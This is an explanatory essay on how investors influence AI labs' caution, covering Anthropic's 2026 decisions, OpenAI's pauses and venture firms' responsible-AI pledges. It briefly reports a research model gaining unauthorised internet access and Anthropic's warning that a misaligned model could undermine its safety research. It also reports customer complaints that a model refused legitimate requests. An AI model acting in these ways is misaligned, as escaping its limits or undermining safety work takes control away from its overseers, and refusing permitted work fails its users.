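OpenAI's history supports a simpler explanation for its speed, that its founders wanted to move fast even without pressure from investors. They themselves decided to create a for-profit company so they could attract talented people and raise enough money to compete, according to OPB's *OpenAI's Sam Altman takes the stand to fend off Elon Musk's accusations* (2026). They also believed that AI could benefit everyone and that no single person should control it. Those beliefs would give them a reason to want to reach the most capable systems first.

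In a private message in 2022, Sutskever complained that OpenAI was not doing enough to "really hurt" Stability AI, a competitor that released its models for anyone to use. Murati replied that she did not want to rush out a model within weeks just because Stability was about to release a similar one. Both were discussing competition, and neither mentioned investors. Brockman testified that becoming a billionaire had been a secondary motive for him, so founders can want money without a venture fund encouraging them.

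Investors also often struggle to control founders. Altman had no controlling vote at OpenAI, but almost all the staff were willing to follow him. Langevoort and Sale argued that at many other start-ups, investors compete for confident founders by offering them more power. A GP with a small stake in a sought-after lab might lose the chance to invest again by demanding faster releases.

Most of the outside money at OpenAI came from Microsoft, whose motives also had little to do with venture funds. Nadella wrote in April 2022 that he did not want Microsoft to become the next IBM while OpenAI became the next Microsoft. A January 2023 memo to Microsoft's board projected a return of $92 billion on its $13 billion investment. Google's AI lab, DeepMind, has no venture investors, yet it competes with OpenAI. If every venture fund had stayed away, cloud companies and ambitious founders might well have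 built the same products at nearly the same speed.

The best reply is that investors don't need to give orders if they decide which labs can afford to compete. Advanced models require enormous computing power. "If there is no funding, there is no big computer," Sutskever testified. A backer that expects a lab to withhold profitable products for ethical reasons can fund a less cautious lab instead. The cautious lab then falls behind and loses staff, who want to work with the best models. Over time, only the labs that investors keep funding remain at the frontier, and their leaders may sincerely believe they chose to move fast on their own.

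The events of November 2023 support part of this argument. OpenAI's directors had full legal power to put the mission ahead of investors, yet they gave way within five days, once Microsoft had offered to hire the staff. But Microsoft was protecting its access to OpenAI's technology and trying to keep the company from breaking up. Nobody has produced evidence that it demanded weaker safety reviews.

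The argument also depends on investors expecting caution to reduce their returns, but some customers pay more for reliable models, and Safe Superintelligence raised $1 billion on a promise of safety. Campbell questioned whether a lab with OpenAI's mission had to stay at the frontier. She testified that huge amounts of computing power were necessary for commercial products but "not necessarily needed to achieve the mission".

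To distinguish between the two explanations, researchers could compare how long labs test their models before release. If testing gets shorter at every lab, including Google, after a competitor launches a model, competition is probably the main cause. If it gets shorter mainly at labs that are about to raise money, investors probably matter more. They would need the labs' internal records of when each test began and ended, and would have to allow for better tools that make testing faster.

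## Anthropic in 2026, when caution met investors' interests

In 2026 Anthropic made four decisions in which caution conflicted with revenue. In February and March it refused the Pentagon's terms for using its model Claude. During the same dispute it dropped a pledge to pause development if its models became too dangerous. In April it kept its strongest model off general sale, and by September it had relaxed some safeguards that customers disliked. Two of these decisions favoured caution and two favoured speed or sales, so they are better evidence about investors' influence than a single dispute would be.

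### The Pentagon's terms

US defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. That autumn the department told Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" of Claude. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two, against lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for such warfare and that existing law had not anticipated the surveillance AI made possible.

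On February 24 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. Otherwise he would label the company a supply-chain risk, a designation the government normally uses against foreign adversaries (O'Brien and Toropin, 2026, *Anthropic refuses to bend to Pentagon on AI safeguards*). Amodei refused. On February 27 President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth told military contractors to end all commercial activity with the company. OpenAI announced its own deal for classified work the same day.

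The contract was small. *Anthropic's investors could be the key to ending its Pentagon standoff* (Mathews, 2026) puts it at about 1% of annual revenue, but the $200 million covered two years, so the yearly share was closer to 0.5%. The ban threatened far more, and Anthropic's finance chief, Krishna Rao, told the court that it could cut 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars", according to The Standard's *Anthropic executives say Pentagon blacklisting could hit billions in sales*. Other executives said that it had disrupted talks worth about $180 million with financial institutions, and that one customer had halved a $10 million contract. Anthropic was asking a judge to block the ban, so its executives had reason to stress the damage.

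In February investors valued Anthropic at about 27 times its annualised revenue. If its valuation fell in proportion to lost revenue, losing $100 million a year from the contract would have cut it by $2.7 billion, or less than 1%. Losing $3 billion a year from the ban would have cut it by $81 billion, or more than a fifth. A fund with a 2% stake would then have lost $1.6 billion on paper, and its GP about $320 million in carry. Investors therefore had a strong reason to prevent the ban, even if they could easily ignore the loss of the contract.

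### Who wanted a compromise

Reuters' *Big tech group supports Anthropic in Pentagon fight* reports that the venture firms Lightspeed and Iconiq contacted Anthropic's executives, and one source said they were also discussing solutions with other investors. Some backers called people they knew in the administration. They focused on avoiding a ban that covered every Pentagon contractor. Several complained that Amodei had antagonised officials, and one person briefed on the matter called it "an ego and diplomacy problem". But investors also told Anthropic they supported it, and some thought Amodei could not give in without alienating employees and customers. No public report describes an investor demanding that Anthropic drop its two limits.

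Smaller shareholders disagreed about the company's position. Mathews spoke to six Anthropic investors; the company had roughly 270 shareholders besides the largest ones. Jacques Tohme of Amerocap "did not agree" with the position. J.D. Russell of Alpha Funds respected it but thought Anthropic should be realistic about America's adversaries, who faced fewer constraints. Alberto Emprin of 3LB Seed Capital publicly supported Amodei. Patrick Hable of 3 Comma Capital expected the dispute to help the company, and said Amodei had done the right thing even if it didn't.

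Amazon was in a more awkward position than the venture firms because it could lose business on either side. It sells to the government, and Anthropic is the largest user of its Trainium AI chips. Its chief executive, Andy Jassy, discussed the dispute with Amodei. But he declined to take Anthropic's side when the subject came up in a meeting with Hegseth, according to *Anthropic's investors don't have its back in its fight with the Pentagon* (Albergotti, 2026). Fortune (2026) noted that a broad reading of Hegseth's order might force Amazon, Google and Nvidia to sell their stakes.

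Amazon and Nvidia belong to the Information Technology Industry Council, which wrote to Hegseth on March 4 with concerns about punishing a supplier over a contract dispute. The letter did not name Anthropic. The council was defending every company that sells to the Pentagon, and OpenAI is a member too, so the letter shows little about what Amazon thought of Anthropic's limits.

The investors' silence is also hard to interpret. One told Albergotti that speaking up might make matters worse, and another said Anthropic had asked its backers to say nothing.

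Anthropic kept both limits and continued negotiating. On March 4, a day after Hegseth signed the formal designation, his under secretary Emil Michael emailed Amodei that "we are very close here". The talks failed, and Anthropic sued on March 9. Investors may have encouraged Amodei to keep talking, but he had been exchanging proposals with Michael since December, well before the reports of investors' involvement.

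They also had little leverage then. Anthropic had closed its $30 billion round earlier in February, so nobody could threaten to withhold that money. A judge had suspended the ban by the time Anthropic raised more in May.

The legal outcome is still mixed. In August, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled that the government had illegally retaliated against Anthropic for its public statements. In September, two of three D.C. Circuit judges sided with the Pentagon in a separate case, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), about its power to exclude Claude under a different law. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear that case. The court had not answered by November 20, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it would probably agree to do so.

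The refusal also brought some commercial benefits. Claude became the most downloaded app in Apple's and Google's stores, and Anthropic had record sign-ups on the Monday after the ban. But most of its revenue comes from businesses, so popularity with consumers could not have made up for losing many large customers.

### The pledge to pause

On the day Hegseth issued his ultimatum, Anthropic published a new version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, its voluntary framework for limiting catastrophic risks. The first version, from 2023, set out safety measures that models would need as they became more capable. Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put those measures in place in time, as GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains. The new version removed that promise, and Anthropic would now stop only if it led the AI race and saw a material risk of catastrophe.

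Anthropic blamed "heightened competition" and weak regulation, according to Firstpost. Semafor quotes an executive who saw no sense in making "unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead". In return, the company promised regular reports on the risks of its models and review by outsiders.

Keeping the old promise could have been very expensive. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $14 billion in February to more than $47 billion in May. Assuming steady growth, a three-month pause that prevented all of it would have cost the company about $4 billion in sales. That estimate is high, because Anthropic could have kept selling its existing models while development was paused. But the company would also have had to pay for computing power it had already ordered, and investors in the May round would probably have offered a lower price.

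There is no public evidence that an investor asked for the change. Anthropic had just raised $30 billion, so it wasn't short of cash. Investors may still have influenced the decision indirectly, by financing the rivals that would have gained ground if Anthropic paused.

In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz writes that many outsiders believe Anthropic broke its word by making the change, and that some now consider labs' safety promises worthless. A pledge to pause matters most when pausing would let a rival get ahead, and the new condition removes the pledge in that case. Anthropic's defenders can reasonably reply that the world may be no safer if one lab pauses and the others don't, but Anthropic already had competitors when it made the promise.

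Anthropic revised the policy four more times by July, according to the changelog in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), and the policy still contains thresholds that trigger extra requirements. On November 2 the company told prospective shareholders that it might "imminently" reach one of them, for AI that dramatically speeds up AI research, according to Rijo (2026) in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*. In a further amendment to its filing on November 10, Anthropic said it had met that threshold, based on what it expected from future models. It went ahead with the listing nine days later.

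### Mythos Preview and the May valuation

On April 7 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. The company decided a general release would be too dangerous. It gave access to about 40 organisations, including Amazon, Apple and Microsoft, so they could secure their own systems.

*What Anthropic's too-dangerous-to-release AI model means for its upcoming IPO* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic agreed to cover the first $100 million of these organisations' costs. That was a little more than one day's sales at its annualised revenue of $30 billion. The larger cost was the revenue Anthropic might have earned by selling Mythos to everyone, perhaps at around five times the price of its previous best model. But the restriction on models of this class ended in June, about nine weeks after the announcement, when Anthropic released one,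 Fable 5, to the general public with added safeguards.

Investors raised Anthropic's valuation from $380 billion to $965 billion while Mythos was restricted. Revenue is a better explanation for the increase than investors rewarding caution.

| Date in 2026 | Annualised revenue | Valuation | Events |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | $14bn | $380bn | Round closes before the Pentagon's ultimatum |
| Early March | $19bn | No new round | The government has just announced its ban |
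| Early April | $30bn | No new round | Anthropic announces Mythos Preview |
| May | over $47bn | $965bn | Mythos is still restricted |

Revenue grew faster than the valuation, as the comparison of Sequoia's two purchases showed. At February's revenue multiple, Anthropic would have been worth almost $1.3 trillion in May. About half of the revenue growth had happened by early April, before Mythos could have contributed much to sales.

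This doesn't prove that investors ignored Mythos. They usually pay a lower multiple for a larger company, so the price could still include a premium for caution. Nobody can observe what they would have paid without Mythos, but if it were 18 times revenue, for example, Mythos would have added almost $120 billion to the valuation.

Even if there was such a premium, it would be hard to tell what it was for. A lab that calls its model too dangerous to sell is also telling investors that the model is very powerful. Investors who cared only about capability would have been as impressed as those who cared about safety. Paulo Shakarian, a computer scientist at Syracuse University, told Nolan that the restricted release was a responsible step and would also appeal to companies' heads of security, who buy AI products.

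The restriction may also have cost Anthropic less than it seemed to. Richard Whaling of Charlemagne Labs, a security start-up, thought Anthropic probably lacked the computing power to offer such a large model to everyone. Anthropic's later accounts are consistent with a shortage. In the third quarter it spent $5 billion on short-term computing contracts, which cost significantly more than its long-term ones. If Whaling was right, Anthropic could not have sold much more access to Mythos in April even without the restriction.

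Mythos also helped Anthropic's relations with the government. On April 17, less than two months after Trump ordered agencies to drop Anthropic, Amodei talked with senior White House officials about working together on the model. News reports said the National Security Agency had begun using it. The restricted release for defensive work therefore gave officials a reason to deal with the company again, as Lightspeed and Iconiq had wanted in March.

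A clearer test would need a lab with plenty of spare computing power to hold back a model that investors already knew was excellent. Investors would then learn nothing new about capability from the announcement, and a change in the share price would mostly reflect their view of the caution.

### Fewer refusals before the listing

Fable 5's safeguards passed sensitive requests, including some about cybersecurity, to a weaker model. Anthropic said this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI and Anthropic keep warning about AI risks, then releasing bigger models*. Customers complained that Fable refused legitimate requests, cost too much and required them to let Anthropic store their data.

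In September, Anthropic released updated models that intervened less often. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* reports that medical and biology questions would trigger 85% fewer interventions and that some users would see about 60% fewer in cybersecurity. Anthropic also introduced a way to monitor business customers' use without storing their data.

Anthropic had commercial reasons to act. Its revenue growth slowed from 144% in the second quarter to 47% in the third. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists the rules on storing data, unpopular models and strong competition from OpenAI among the likely causes. Nothing published shows an investor asking for fewer safeguards, and none needed to, because customers were already complaining and investors would soon see the sales figures in the company's prospectus.

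Safeguards can intervene less often without protecting less. Suppose the old safeguards intervened 1,000 times, including 50 times against real attempts at misuse. An 85% cut leaves 150 interventions, which could still stop all 50 attempts if Anthropic removed only false alarms, but would stop only seven or eight if it cut interventions at random. To judge the change, outsiders would need to know how many dangerous requests the new models let through, and the percentages Anthropic announced do not include that.

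OpenAI, by contrast, moved towards tighter safeguards in the same week. It said its Astra model had reached a "critical" level of cybersecurity ability, limited the strongest of those abilities to trusted testers, and warned that its safeguards might block legitimate work. Both labs were preparing to go public, so a coming listing does not by itself make a lab loosen its safeguards. But OpenAI was further from its listing than Anthropic and had less immediate need to please public investors.

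### What shareholders were told, and who chooses the board

Anthropic's prospectus is unusually frank about danger. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction, the Pentagon* (Nolan, 2026) reports that about 94 of its roughly 300 pages cover risks, including "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Anthropic wrote that its models increasingly do its safety research, that a misaligned model could undermine that work, and that the company may become less able to tell whether its models are aligned. It also warned that the insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic accident. Because shareholders have limited liability, victims would bear most of such a loss.

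Warnings like these protect a company from lawsuits by disappointed shareholders without committing it to spend anything on safety. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic played down both the danger and its willingness to pay to avoid it. He also notes that the company would slow down only as part of an industry-wide effort, and that it expects to fall behind if it doesn't use AI to speed up its own research.

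Anthropic's legal structure gives its directors more freedom than directors of an ordinary company have. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) says that, as a public benefit corporation like OpenAI, the company must balance shareholders' financial interests against those of the people it affects and its purpose of developing AI for humanity's long-term benefit. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that this duty might lead some investors to pay less for the shares.

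Control of the company is separate from ownership.

| Holder | Power after the listing |
|---|---|
| Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake | Elects a majority of the board |
| The seven co-founders, through one special share | 50.1% of the vote on most other matters, including the remaining directors |
| Venture firms and the public | One vote per ordinary share, less than half of the total |
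| Amazon, Google and most other strategic partners | Generally no votes |

There is no public record of how Spark's Yasmin Razavi, still the only investor on the board, voted on any of the four decisions. Spark owns about 1% of the company, while Amazon and Google own about 28.4% between them, according to VCCircle.

This arrangement was not fully in place when Anthropic refused the Pentagon and changed its policy. The trust's appointees became a majority of the board only afterward, in April. Before the listing, a large enough majority of investors could also end the trust's role, according to Fortune (2026). No report suggests they threatened to. The founders and employees together can now overrule the trust, Mowshowitz writes, so its independence depends partly on people who own a lot of stock.

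### OpenAI's pauses

OpenAI paused some of its work twice while it was trying to raise money. On August 18 it announced a two-week pause in some reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results, Axios reported. From September 20 to October 1 it paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models because a research model had gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI described the second pause in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) and said it now trains its frontier models without live internet access.

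Idle computing power and delayed releases cost money, though OpenAI has not published a figure. The second pause came while the company was negotiating its autumn funding round and seeking a higher valuation than investors had offered. It still raised $15 billion by mid-November. The pauses may have kept it from getting the full valuation it wanted, but investors could have resisted that price for many other reasons, including OpenAI's enormous computing bills.

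The pauses were also short, and the second followed a failure that OpenAI could hardly ignore. An investor who cared only about profit might also have wanted to pause, because a model that escaped onto the internet could have ruined the company. Anthropic's old pledge would have required more, since it applied before anything had gone wrong and had no fixed end date.

### The same decisions under other owners

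Of the possible explanations for investors' tolerance, fast growth fits the evidence best. It explains why Anthropic could offend the government in February and still raise $65 billion in May, and why Mythos's absence from the market did not worry investors. Defying the Pentagon does not seem to have been the main cause of the growth. Annualised revenue had risen from $14 billion to $19 billion by March 4, five days after the ban, so the increase must have begun before the ban.

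Growth doesn't explain why Anthropic was cautious in some cases but not others. The company held firm against the Pentagon, where its founders' values and its employees' expectations were at stake, but gave way on the pause pledge and the refusals, where competitors could take its customers. Founders who owned the whole company might well have made the same four choices.

Google's case is partly comparable. In 2018 it was a listed company with no venture funds pressing for an exit, and it declined to renew a Pentagon contract for analysing drone footage after many employees protested. Employees seem to have mattered more there than the type of shareholder. They probably mattered at Anthropic too, since some of its investors thought giving in would drive staff away. OpenAI accepted a Pentagon deal but said its contract contained the same two limits, so the difference between the labs may be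 in the contract wording and in how each dealt with officials.

Anthropic's backers are also atypical. Many of the early ones had ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good possible, and everyone who invested later knew the company's reputation for caution. One investor recalled a 2023 dinner where Amodei's body twisted as he talked about the dangers of AI. People who disliked that attitude could have invested elsewhere. The backers' patience with Anthropic is therefore weak evidence of how venture firms would treat a lab that became cautious after they had invested.

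Anthropic also never had to choose between caution and survival. By Mowshowitz's count, it had raised $141 billion when it published its prospectus and still had $131 billion. A lab with six months of cash left and a dangerous model ready would face much stronger pressure to sell it. Its investors could also set conditions on the next funding round, which Anthropic's investors never had the chance to do.

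## Venture firms' responsible AI commitments of 2023

On November 14, 2023, three days before OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman, a group of venture firms promised to encourage caution at the AI companies they funded. That day, Responsible Innovation Labs (RIL), a nonprofit coalition of investors and technology executives, published five voluntary commitments for start-ups and their investors. Gina Raimondo, the US commerce secretary, attended the launch in San Francisco. Hemant Taneja, head of the venture firm General Catalyst, had founded RIL with two former executives of the payments company Stripe, according to Fortune's *Commerce Department and VC firms partner to encourage responsible AI use* (2023).

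Thirty-five investors had signed the commitments by the launch, including Lux Capital, Bain Capital and Mayfield, according to Axios' *Commerce boosts new effort on responsible AI for startups* (2023). Insight Partners, Ribbit Capital and SoftBank's investment arm also signed. By February 2024, more than 100 venture funds and other technology organisations had joined, according to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler's client note *Venture coalition commitments encourage responsible AI development in absence of regulatory guidance*.

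Responsible Innovation Labs (RIL) aimed the commitments at young companies, which rarely have specialists in AI safety. The frontier labs helped write the commitments. *Overview*, a 2023 RIL planning document, lists an Anthropic policy analyst in the working group and records that OpenAI and Anthropic had endorsed the effort.

### What the signatories promised

The table lists the five headings as they appear in Ben's Bites' *Responsible Innovation Lab* and explains what they mean in practice, based mainly on Lowenstein Sandler's reading.

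| Commitment | What a company would do | What an investor would look for |
|---|---|---|
| Secure organizational buy-in | Set up internal oversight of AI | Founders who share the aims |
| Foster trust through transparency | Document how it builds its systems | Clear explanations of the product |
| Forecast AI risks and benefits | Work out who could gain or be hurt | A written forecast |
| Audit and test to ensure product safety | Test the product, partly by attacking it | Detailed test plans and results |
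| Make regular and ongoing improvements | Keep fixing problems after release | Someone who monitors how people use the product |

The investors' own obligations were light. Under a draft described in Axios' *VC firms working with D.C. to "self-regulate" AI startup investing* (2023), firms would "consider" the commitments during due diligence and encourage their companies to adopt them. A firm could meet both obligations and still invest in a company that had done no testing.

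According to Venture Daily's *Top VC Firms Unite to Create Protocol*, RIL's planning document called the protocol an "accountability mechanism", but RIL left enforcement to each firm and its investors. The AI companies that made similar promises to the White House in July 2023 faced no compliance checks either. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies* (2023) notes that breaking a public promise could still expose a company to action by the Federal Trade Commission, which polices deceptive business practices. That threat is weaker for a venture firm, because a regulator would struggle to prove that the firm had failed to consider something.

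### Objections and answers

Marc Andreessen of Andreessen Horowitz responded to the pledge with "Absolutely not", according to Axios' *Why Silicon Valley doesn't agree on AI's future* (2023). PYMNTS (2023) reports that some founders cancelled meetings with signatories, and that one chief executive thanked RIL for a "very helpful list to not accept money from". These critics feared that the commitments would hurt open-source AI, which anyone can download and change, and lead to rules that only large companies could afford to follow.

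Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the AI research group Fast.AI, objected to the fourth commitment. He wrote that nobody can "ensure" the safety of a general-purpose model and that trying would probably make it less safe. Others doubted that venture investors could audit a model at all.

Taneja replied the next day. He agreed that open source was important, promised that government would hear from founders at every stage, and distinguished a company's internal governance from regulation. He also wanted to avoid excessive rules, such as some European proposals. Insight Partners defended the pledge as ordinary investment "hygiene", according to InvestmentNews' *Top VC firms pledge responsible strategy on AI startups* (2023).

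Howard was right about the wording, since no test can guarantee that a product is safe. But a start-up usually sells a product for a particular purpose and can test for the mistakes that matter in that use. The fear of regulation was harder to answer, because a Commerce Department official had described the commitments as a bridge to regulation. Taneja wanted to work with the government and Andreessen wanted to resist it, but neither was asking for strict new laws.

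### The record since 2023

Nobody has published a record of whether the signatories kept their commitments. The resources that Responsible Innovation Labs listed up to mid-2025 include a guide to elections but no progress report, and web searches for one find nothing. The group posted weekly AI news until March 2024, then added nothing to that series until an essay in August 2025.

No signatory seems to have publicly withdrawn or named an investment it refused because of the commitments. Investment agreements are private, so some may include the commitments without outsiders knowing. The commitments were supposed to lead to federal regulation, but it did not follow, and in January 2025 President Trump revoked President Biden's executive order on AI.

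Radical Ventures, a Canadian signatory, released the framework it uses to examine AI companies and taught it to other venture investors through case studies. This is good evidence that Radical took the subject seriously, but it does not show whether the framework changed any of the firm's decisions.

### Outside assessments

Other organisations have examined venture firms' checks, but not their compliance with RIL's commitments. In 2021 Amnesty International reviewed the 50 largest venture firms and three start-up accelerators against the United Nations' principles on business and human rights. Amnesty International UK's *World's top ten venture capital firms all failing over human rights* reports that only one, the European firm Atomico, had human rights checks that might meet the standard. Eight of the ten largest, including Sequoia, Andreessen Horowitz and General Catalyst, showed no sign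 of any checks, while Insight Partners did some.

Amnesty International's *Silicon Shadows* (2023), written with the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, covered 12 large investors in generative AI. Only one stated that it examined human rights before investing, and three mentioned a public commitment to responsible technology. General Catalyst and Insight were among the 12, but the researchers sent their last letters five days before RIL published the firms' pledge, so the study did not test it. None of the 12 replied, so the results rest on public documents, which can omit a firm's private checks or include policies it ignores.

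Reframe Venture, a network formerly called VentureESG, surveyed 56 venture investors between September 2025 and February 2026. About 73% thought that companies with better data and AI practices were more likely to succeed financially, according to Fehlinger (2026), in *Pioneering VC Survey*. But only 14%, about eight people, rated their own firm's assessment of AI risk as good, according to ImpactAlpha's *VCs agree responsible AI is good business*, an article by Reframe's head of research. UK Private Capital's *Field Notes from SuperReturn Venture* (2026) reports that fewer than half included responsible AI in due diligence.

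The true figures for the industry are probably worse. Reframe sent the survey to its own members and to a network of investors who want their money to do social good, and people uninterested in the subject were less likely to answer.

LPs could demand more. The Principles for Responsible Investment, a UN-backed network of investors, publishes a questionnaire for LPs to send to venture firms before committing money. The questions cover whether a firm puts social and environmental conditions in its deals, whether those conditions are legally binding, and how it reports serious incidents. None of them mentions AI. The questionnaire defines an incident as an event that does substantial harm both to an investment and to the people connected with it. Read literally, this definition would exclude an accident that injured strangers but did not affect the company's value.

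LPs also differ in how much pressure they can put on venture firms. Reframe Venture's *Almost-Year-End-Wrap-Up* (2025) argues that LPs can ask for more while venture firms are struggling to raise funds, and reports that some large LPs already require reporting on AI. But Pandian and Dunbar, who worked on private equity at PRI, heard that some LPs were afraid to question managers in case they lost their place in a successful fund. The LPs of the firms with the best access to frontier labs have the most reason to worry about losing their place.

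### A safety check on one start-up

Suppose a start-up sells hospitals a chatbot that answers patients' questions about their medicines, and a fund is considering paying $10 million for a tenth of the company. The GP first asks who a wrong answer could hurt, who has tested the product, where patients' data goes, and who in the company can stop a release. It also asks which lab's model the chatbot uses and what happens when the lab changes it. Project Liberty Institute's *Venture Capital Tools for Responsible and Impactful Investment in AI* (2025) describes a toolkit released in late 2025 that covers similar topics, including hidden weaknesses and dependence on one supplier.

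The GP then pays a pharmacist to grade 1,000 of the chatbot's answers. If none is dangerous, and the test questions resemble real ones, the GP can be 95% confident that fewer than about 0.3% of all the chatbot's answers are dangerous. A chatbot that answers 100,000 questions a month could still give almost 300 dangerous answers in that time. The test would very likely catch a chatbot that gives dangerous advice once in a hundred answers, but it has more than a one-in-three chance of missing one that does so once in a thousand.

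The GP then needs to put the conditions in the final contract, because most of a term sheet, the short outline of a deal, is not binding. The company might agree to test every new version before release and to tell its board about any serious injury within three days. The fund might pay $6 million at once and the other $4 million after an independent trial in one hospital.

After investing, the GP receives a quarterly report on injuries, dangerous answers and test results. It reports serious incidents to its LPs if its agreement with them requires it. According to the summary in Altiorem's *Responsible investing maturity matrix*, Reframe's guide for venture firms treats due diligence and incident monitoring as basic steps, and conditions in legal documents as advanced ones.

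Suppose the company skips the tests on a new version to win a large contract. The fund can withhold the $4 million if it hasn't paid it yet. If it has a board seat, it can try to persuade the other directors to withdraw the version or replace the chief executive, but it can't do either alone with a tenth of the shares. It can refuse to join the next round, which would warn other investors but lower the value of its own stake. It can sue the company for breach of their contract, but a court would normally compensate the fund for its own losses, not those of patients, who aren't parties to the contract. If the chatbot is selling well, the fund may not have any losses.

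Competition weakens all of these steps. *Reference Check Questions Founders Should Ask Investors* (2026), a guide for founders by the venture firm CRV, says investors typically spend weeks on due diligence. A founder with several offers can give them only days, as happened to Tiger Global's rivals in 2021.

| Step | One investor, six weeks | Several investors, four days |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | Interviews with staff and hospitals | One call with the founder |
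| Testing | 1,000 answers, so up to 0.3% could be dangerous | 100 answers, so up to 3% could be |
| Conditions | Binding tests and a delayed payment | A promise of reasonable efforts |
| Reporting | Quarterly safety figures and a board seat | Financial figures only |
| If the company breaks a condition | Withhold $4 million | Complain, or stay out of the next round |

Most investors in frontier labs have small stakes and few board seats, which puts them in the position described in the right-hand column. Even a careful investor can get a misleading answer, as did the one who asked Zenefits about unlicensed staff. Harris argues in *Red Flags Are (Mostly) in the Eye of the Beholder* that most failures of due diligence are obvious only in hindsight.

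### When checks pay for themselves

Suppose the full check costs $100,000. Without it, the start-up has a 4% chance of an accident that would wipe out the fund's $10 million stake, and the check halves that chance. The check therefore saves the fund $200,000 on average, twice its cost. But if patients rarely sue and regulators do little, so that an accident would reduce the stake by only a tenth, the check saves $20,000 on average and is not worth paying for.

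The larger cost of the check may be the delay. If the fund expects to make $5 million more from this company than from its next-best choice, and five extra weeks raise the chance of losing the deal by 10 percentage points, the delay costs $500,000 on average. The GP would do better financially to skip the check, even though the accident would destroy its investment.

This changes once the fund owns the shares. If its stake grows to $200 million, halving a 4% risk of losing it reduces the expected loss by $4 million, and the fund no longer risks losing the deal. The financial case for checks is strongest late in a company's life, but by then the founder has many other investors to choose from, so the fund has less power to insist on checks.

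Large customers can solve part of this problem. If hospitals refuse to buy an untested chatbot, the company selling it has to pay for tests, whatever its investors think. ImpactAlpha reports that big companies are becoming stricter about the AI they buy, and the World Economic Forum's *Responsible AI Playbook for Investors* (2024) lists an advantage in competitive bidding among the benefits of responsible practices. Consumer products get much less of this scrutiny because individual users, such as teenagers, don't have a purchasing department to vet what they choose.

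Insurance can work in a similar way. If an insurer charged the start-up $150,000 a year less for passing an independent test, the saving would more than cover the cost of the check. But insurers need records of past accidents to set such prices, and new AI products have few. Investors also have reason to check a product if regulation can keep it off the market. When negotiators agreed the European Union's AI Act in December 2023, Amnesty International's *Venture capital firms funding generative artificial intelligence ignoring duty* (2023) noted that high-risk systems would need an assessment of their effect on fundamental rights. Investors in Reframe's survey were more frustrated by uncertainty about what rules would require than by the cost of following them.

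Lawsuits are the least reliable of these incentives for a fund that can sell early. Character.AI's investors had sold their shares before the first family sued.

Reframe found that most venture investors expect responsible companies to earn more. This is weak evidence that those companies do earn more, because it measures opinion and because Reframe offers training and tools on the subject. A better test would compare the returns and accident rates of similar start-ups that did and did not go through responsible AI checks.

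### Duties to limited partners

Some managers argue that they have no right to put safety first, because they are investing their LPs' money and owe them loyalty. This argument is weak against a $100,000 safety check that saves $200,000, since protecting an investment is part of a manager's job. It is stronger when safety conflicts with the LPs' returns. If a GP makes a company delay a product to prevent $50 million of harm that the company would never have to pay for, and the delay costs the fund $5 million, the LPs bear most of that cost while the benefit goes to people outside the fund.

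LPs can agree to that in advance. Delaware law lets a fund's contract expand or restrict the manager's duties, and PRI asks in its questionnaire whether the contract, or a separate agreement with an individual LP, includes commitments on responsible investment. Many LPs may be willing. *Investors Backing Venture Capital Are Concerned by the Social Impact of AI* (Fehlinger, 2025) reports that 75% of the American and European LPs in one survey saw harm from data and AI as a significant long-term investment risk. ImpactAlpha's *Responsible AI is top of mind for big institutional LPs* describes interviews with 26 of the largest LPs, none of which planned to do less responsible investing than two years earlier.

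A pension fund has a financial reason to care about harm to outsiders, because it owns shares in thousands of other companies that might bear the cost. But that doesn't mean it has agreed to accept a lower return. A GP who wants the freedom to delay a profitable product to protect outsiders should write that freedom into the contract before raising the fund, when LPs who disagree can still decline to invest.
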